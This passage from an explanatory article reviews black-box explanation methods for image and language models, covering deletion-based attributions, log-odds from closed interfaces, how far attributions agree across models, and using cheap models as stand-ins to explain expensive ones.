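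The box also makes the task easy. When the researchers measured how much of the heatmap fell inside the object's exact outline, no method they tested this way put more than 60% of it there, and Grad-CAM lost most of its advantage. They did not run this stricter test on LIME, RISE or occlusion.

Finally, the eight networks ranged in size from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, and Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of architecture from that of size. Separating the two would require a benchmark with several sizes of each architecture.

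None of these three vision studies uses the same black-box method to compare heatmaps from a convolutional network and a transformer of equal size and accuracy, with a noise floor for each. The evidence that explanations for images differ between architectures is therefore suggestive, and the size of the difference is unknown.

### Sending language models the same altered text

Text has one advantage over images because an analyst can delete a word and send the shorter text to any language model without putting anything in the word's place. The shorter text may be ungrammatical.

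The units deleted from the text have to be whole words or sentences, not each model's own tokens. One model might split "unimpressive" into "un" and "impressive", while another splits it into "unimp" and "ressive". Deleting the first token would leave "impressive" for one model and "ressive" for the other, and their answers could differ because they received different texts.

Next, the analyst needs a number to explain. For a yes-or-no question, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, used the log-odds of the two answers. A language model calculates a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and the log-probability of a token t is

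ln P(t) = score(t) − C

where C depends on the scores of all the tokens. An outsider who sees only a few log-probabilities can't recover C, but it cancels when one is subtracted from another:

ln P(yes) − ln P(no) = score(yes) − score(no)

If an interface returns log-probabilities of −0.2 for "yes" and −1.8 for "no", the log-odds of "yes" over "no" are 1.6. Deleting a sentence from the input might reduce them to 0.4, which gives that sentence an attribution of 1.2. The analyst doesn't need the probabilities of any other tokens to calculate this.

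Closed interfaces may not provide even these two numbers. Those that return log-probabilities usually give them only for the most likely tokens at each step, so "no" can be missing from the list when the model is very sure of "yes". Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because neither gives users any log-probabilities. Users can still count repeated answers from such models, but this costs much more. MCal's correction, which needs the scores, also becomes harder to use.

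Free text requires another step. MExGen, a method for explaining text generated by language models, and several similar methods use a scoring function that turns each output into a number. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, followed this approach for short answers to factual questions:

1. Ask the model the original question and keep its answer.
2. Alter the prompt and ask again.
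3. Use a separate small model to convert each answer into an embedding that represents its meaning.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and lower when they don't.

LIME or KernelSHAP can then explain the similarity as they would any other score. A word is important if removing it makes the new answer less similar to the original.

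The explanation now depends on two models, the one that answers and the one that measures similarity. Embeddings of "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" can be close, so a deletion that reverses the answer might get a small attribution. If one language model answers "Paris" and another "Lyon", their explanations also describe what supports two different answers. Using one fixed answer for both models avoids this, but it requires that answer's probability, which a closed interface may not provide.

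### Do language models depend on the same sentences?

Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset, each with a passage of text. They deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change in the log-odds, which gave 27,516 attributions per model.

For each pair of models, r² measures the share of the variation in one model's predictions or attributions that a straight-line fit to the other's explains. The median r² over all pairs was 0.72 for predictions and 0.45 for attributions (a correlation of about 0.67). Shuffling the attributions gave 0.175, and repeating the measurements gave at least 0.913. The attributions of different models therefore agreed well above chance, but much less than they would have if they differed only by noise.

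Agreement ranged from 0.03 to 0.83 and was highest between two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, was an outlier. Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered the median to 0.17, so two models that depend on the same sentence may still respond to different words in it.

Language models appear to agree more on answers than on reasons, partly because the figure for predictions pools all the questions. Suppose one model's log-odds of yes are 2 and 3 for two questions whose answer is yes, and −2 and −3 for two whose answer is no. Another model gives 3 and 2, then −3 and −2. Within each pair, the models give opposite orderings of which answer is more certain. Over all four questions, r² is still 0.85, because both models separate yes from no.

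Chlenski and colleagues therefore divided the questions by their correct answer, and then kept only those that both models got right.

| BoolQ questions | Agreement on predictions | Agreement on attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is yes | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is no | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Yes, and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| No, and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

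Most of the gap disappears when the yes questions and the no questions are analyzed separately. Among questions that both models answered correctly, attributions agreed more than predictions did. This reversal does not prove that the models agree more on reasons, because keeping only correct answers also narrows the range of predictions, which lowers r². But it undermines the simple claim that models give the same answers for different reasons.

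The open models also expose their attention weights. For two of them, the weights on each part of the text agreed very closely, with a median r² of 0.90. Yet attention accounted for only about 0.2% of the variation in the effect of deleting that part. Attention weights alone would have suggested that the two models worked almost identically, so the black-box deletion test was more informative for comparing them.

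An r² is also unaffected by differences in scale, so it would be 1 even if one model's log-odds always changed twice as much as the other's.

The results come mainly from questions with a few fixed answers, and Chlenski and colleagues leave open-ended writing to future work. They deleted only one part at a time, which can miss evidence that appears twice in a passage. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The open models are all transformers, so the study compares differences in training and size more than differences in architecture. Whether a language model with another architecture would depend on the same sentences is still unknown.

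### Can a cheap model stand in for an expensive one?

If explanations carried over well enough, an analyst could save money by querying a cheap model to explain an expensive one. Liu and colleagues calculate that explaining GPT-4o's outputs for 50 prompts, with 1,000 altered copies of each prompt, takes 50,000 queries and costs more than $100. Small open models can run on a single consumer graphics card.

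They tested this with LIME and KernelSHAP on twelve language models. They fitted the explanation to the cheap model's answers to altered prompts, then checked how often it predicted the expensive model's answers to the same prompts. They compared this with an explanation fitted to the expensive model itself. For GPT-4o, explanations from Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters reached over 90% of the accuracy of explanations fitted to GPT-4o itself.

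Because this doesn't work for every task, they added two checks. Before using a cheap model, the analyst explains up to 50 prompts with both models and tests statistically whether the cheap model's explanations are at least 90% as accurate as the expensive model's. After that, the analyst uses the cheap explanation only when both models give the same answer to a prompt, and otherwise pays for the expensive one. The first check was rarely wrong when it approved a model. With both checks and the best cheap model, LIME explanations of GPT-4o cost about a fourteenth as much for judging sentiment, a sixth for multiple-choice questions and a tenth for short factual answers.

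Two explanations can highlight different words even when one reaches 90% of the other's accuracy. Suppose the expensive model classifies 90% of the altered copies of a review as positive, and its own explanation correctly predicts 95% of its classifications. A rule that always predicts "positive" is right 90% of the time, which is about 95% of the explanation's accuracy, so it would pass the check without containing any information about the words. This is one way the results of Liu and colleagues can be consistent with the much lower agreement on attributions in *Surrogate Fidelity*.

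Tests are more convincing when the ranking affects the result. Liu and colleagues removed the least important worked examples from prompts for as long as GPT-4o kept at least 90% of its performance. On average over eight tasks, this removed 60% of the examples when the ranking came from GPT-4o, 55% when it came from a cheap Qwen model and 46% when it was random. The Qwen ranking therefore achieved 92% of the reduction achieved with GPT-4o's own ranking, but only about 65% of the improvement over random removal.

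The cheap model did better at finding harmful examples. The researchers added misleading examples to prompts until GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 80%, then removed every example with a negative attribution. On a sentiment task, accuracy recovered to 94.2% with GPT-4o's own explanations, 94.0% with the cheap model's and 87.1% with random removal. Examples designed to mislead one language model probably mislead others too, which makes this an easier test for a stand-in model than ordinary text.

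Chlenski and colleagues also looked at single prompts, using Qwen 2.5-14B as a stand-in for GPT-4o. In the third of prompts where one sentence gave the strongest support for the answer, Qwen identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance and 63% by choosing a sentence by word overlap. In the other two thirds, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help predict when it would identify the right sentence.

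Using a cheap model as a stand-in for an expensive one is also unsuitable for finding out how the two differ, because it assumes that their explanations are the same. Simple explanations may not need a stand-in. The BoolQ prompts had about eight parts each, so deleting one part at a time takes about nine queries to the expensive model, including one for the full prompt. If that is too many, the analyst can query the expensive model only twice, with and without the sentence that the cheap model ranked first. This shows whether that sentence matters to the expensive model, but not whether another sentence matters more.
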